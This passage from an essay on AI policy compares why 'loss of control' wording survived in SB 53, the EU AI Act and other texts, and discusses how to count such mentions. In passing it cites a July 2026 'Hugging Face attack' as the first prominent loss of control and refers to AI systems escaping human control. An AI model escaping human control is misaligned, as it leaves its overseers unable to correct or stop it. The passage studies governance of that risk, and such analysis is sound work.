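Companies fought these laws over copyright, audits, liability and the number of separate state rules, but hardly ever over the wording on control, partly because many of them already used it. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety policy covers abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", and that OpenAI has discussed loss of control in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes OpenAI's account of how its practices match the European code. The article appeared on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

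California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are useful to compare because they had the same senator, the same governor and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, yet Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second a year later. In the veto message, which KQED quotes, he complained that SB 1047 looked only at the largest models and might therefore leave people with "a false sense of security". SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, so that objection cannot have been decisive. The important changes were that SB 53 dropped the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that would be meaningful "and that he would sign".

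The EU's AI Act allows a similar comparison, because the same legislators amended both halves of it in the same regulation. They postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on a very large number of businesses, but kept the dates for general-purpose models, where the chairs had expected 5 to 15 companies to carry the heaviest duties. More than 40 European companies had asked for a delay to both. It seems plausible that a duty on a handful of mostly American firms meets less opposition in the European Parliament than one on every employer with hiring software. The late standards also gave legislators a respectable reason for delay, but only for the high-risk duties.

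A narrow duty did not always protect a text. The reporting duty in Biden's order imposed the lightest burden of any of these texts, and would have taken a handful of rich companies very little time. President Trump revoked it because he objected to the order as a whole, and probably nobody weighed the burden of that one duty. A narrow duty makes a rule easier to adopt, but it offers little protection when someone wants to scrap the whole document.

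Company acceptance may also be weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, according to KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. The state laws rely on such policies, and California's does not forbid companies from promising less.

Legislators narrowed the state definitions until they could pass, but the first prominent loss of control, the Hugging Face attack, then fell outside them, or was borderline enough that OpenAI could reasonably decide not to report it. A broader text like SB 1047 would have worked better in July 2026 if it had been law.

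### Room left by Congress

The last explanation is that the states acted because the federal government did not. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, writes that the United States has no national AI framework and no federal standard for reporting on AI safety, and expects the deadlock to last for years. Congress has had chances to block state legislation, beginning with the moratorium proposed in 2025.

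The gap in federal law was surely a condition for California's law, but it cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one bill in September 2024 and signed another in September 2025, because Congress had passed no frontier AI law by either date. Trump's revocation of the Biden order may have widened the gap in the meantime, but the order's duties were so light that a governor content to rely on them in 2024 would not have missed much. The changes to the bill itself are a more direct explanation.

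Congress has not legislated on the subject, so all fifty states were free to pass laws of this kind, and three have. All three are large, rich states where Democrats control the government, and California has most of the leading developers. Those facts probably did more to produce the laws than Congress's inaction, although they could not have mattered without it.

The lack of a central law does not explain where the wording lasted outside the United States. The EU has a central law that binds 27 countries, and it contains the strongest duties of any text in the table. Britain has no frontier AI statute, and it has ministerial statements and a research programme but no duties on anyone.

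### Counting the words

A yearly count of how often governments used these words would help. The closest substitute is the review of 130 works by Stix and colleagues, but they searched mostly research for scenarios and did not set out to measure change in government documents over time.

Of the texts compared so far, the five main ones standing at the end of 2024 do not use "loss of control" in their passages on control. Six later texts, all written by legislators or code drafters, do use the phrase: the EU's code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act. Three other later texts, which came from a president or summit hosts, do not contain the word "control" at all: Trump's first AI order, his security order of June 2026 and the Paris statement.

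This tally covers hand-picked documents. A proper count would be difficult, partly because the phrase has other meanings in government. Stix and colleagues found that in American data-protection rules "loss of control" can refer to unauthorised access to personal information. In car safety it can mean a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, and in medicine it has been used for the uncontrolled spread of latent infections. A search of all federal documents would mostly find these other uses.

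The meaning of the phrase is also changing within writing on AI. Goldstein's "crisis of control" has two parts, and the first is malevolent people using AI to make weapons. A program counting "control" would score all of it as concern about models' own conduct, though half is about misuse. A search for "loss of control" would miss Virkkunen's line that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", which expresses the worry about losing control without using the phrase.

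Counting mentions also ignores their legal weight. SB 53 uses "loss of control" only a few times, but one of those uses can lead to a $1 million fine. A research agenda might use the phrase on every page and bind nobody. If New York and Illinois each count as a new mention, one drafting decision in California is counted three times. A useful study would count entries that cover a system's own conduct, record who issued each document and whether it binds anyone, and mark copied passages.

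### A few cases that copied one another

Comparative researchers call the copying Galton's problem. In the 1880s Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs because societies that share a custom may have borrowed it from one another, so a hundred examples might amount to far fewer independent ones. The objection has some force here, because the EU borrowed its recital from Bletchley and the code builds on the recital. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors borrowed from all three states. Bengio also connects some of the cases, since he chairs the international report, helped lead the drafting of the code and advises the AI Office. The borrowing may continue, since CSET thought the code's safety chapter might shape expectations of frontier AI governance worldwide.

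The eight rows of the first table therefore reflect perhaps four or five separate decisions. That is too few for statistical analysis, and almost any explanation would fit at least one of them.

A single case can still show that a condition is not necessary or not sufficient. The British institute shows that the subject can survive outside statutes, and SB 1047 shows that distinguished supporters are not always enough. Statutes and experts may still matter, but estimating how much would require many more cases, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

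Comparing cases that share most of their circumstances is more informative than comparing the whole set. There are three such pairs: the two institutes, the two California bills, and the two halves of the AI Act. The cases in each pair still differ in more than one respect. For example, the later California bill imposed lighter duties, and by then the governor also had an expert report of his own. The public record is not enough to separate the effects of these two changes.

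Few officials have explained why they cut or kept a sentence, though their accounts would be more useful than another dozen texts. Lutnick gave no reason in his statement for leaving out the conduct of American models. Before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot did give a reason, that there was no evidence of AI systems escaping human control, but it no longer holds. If the hosts of the next summit leave the subject out again, lack of evidence was probably never the main reason.
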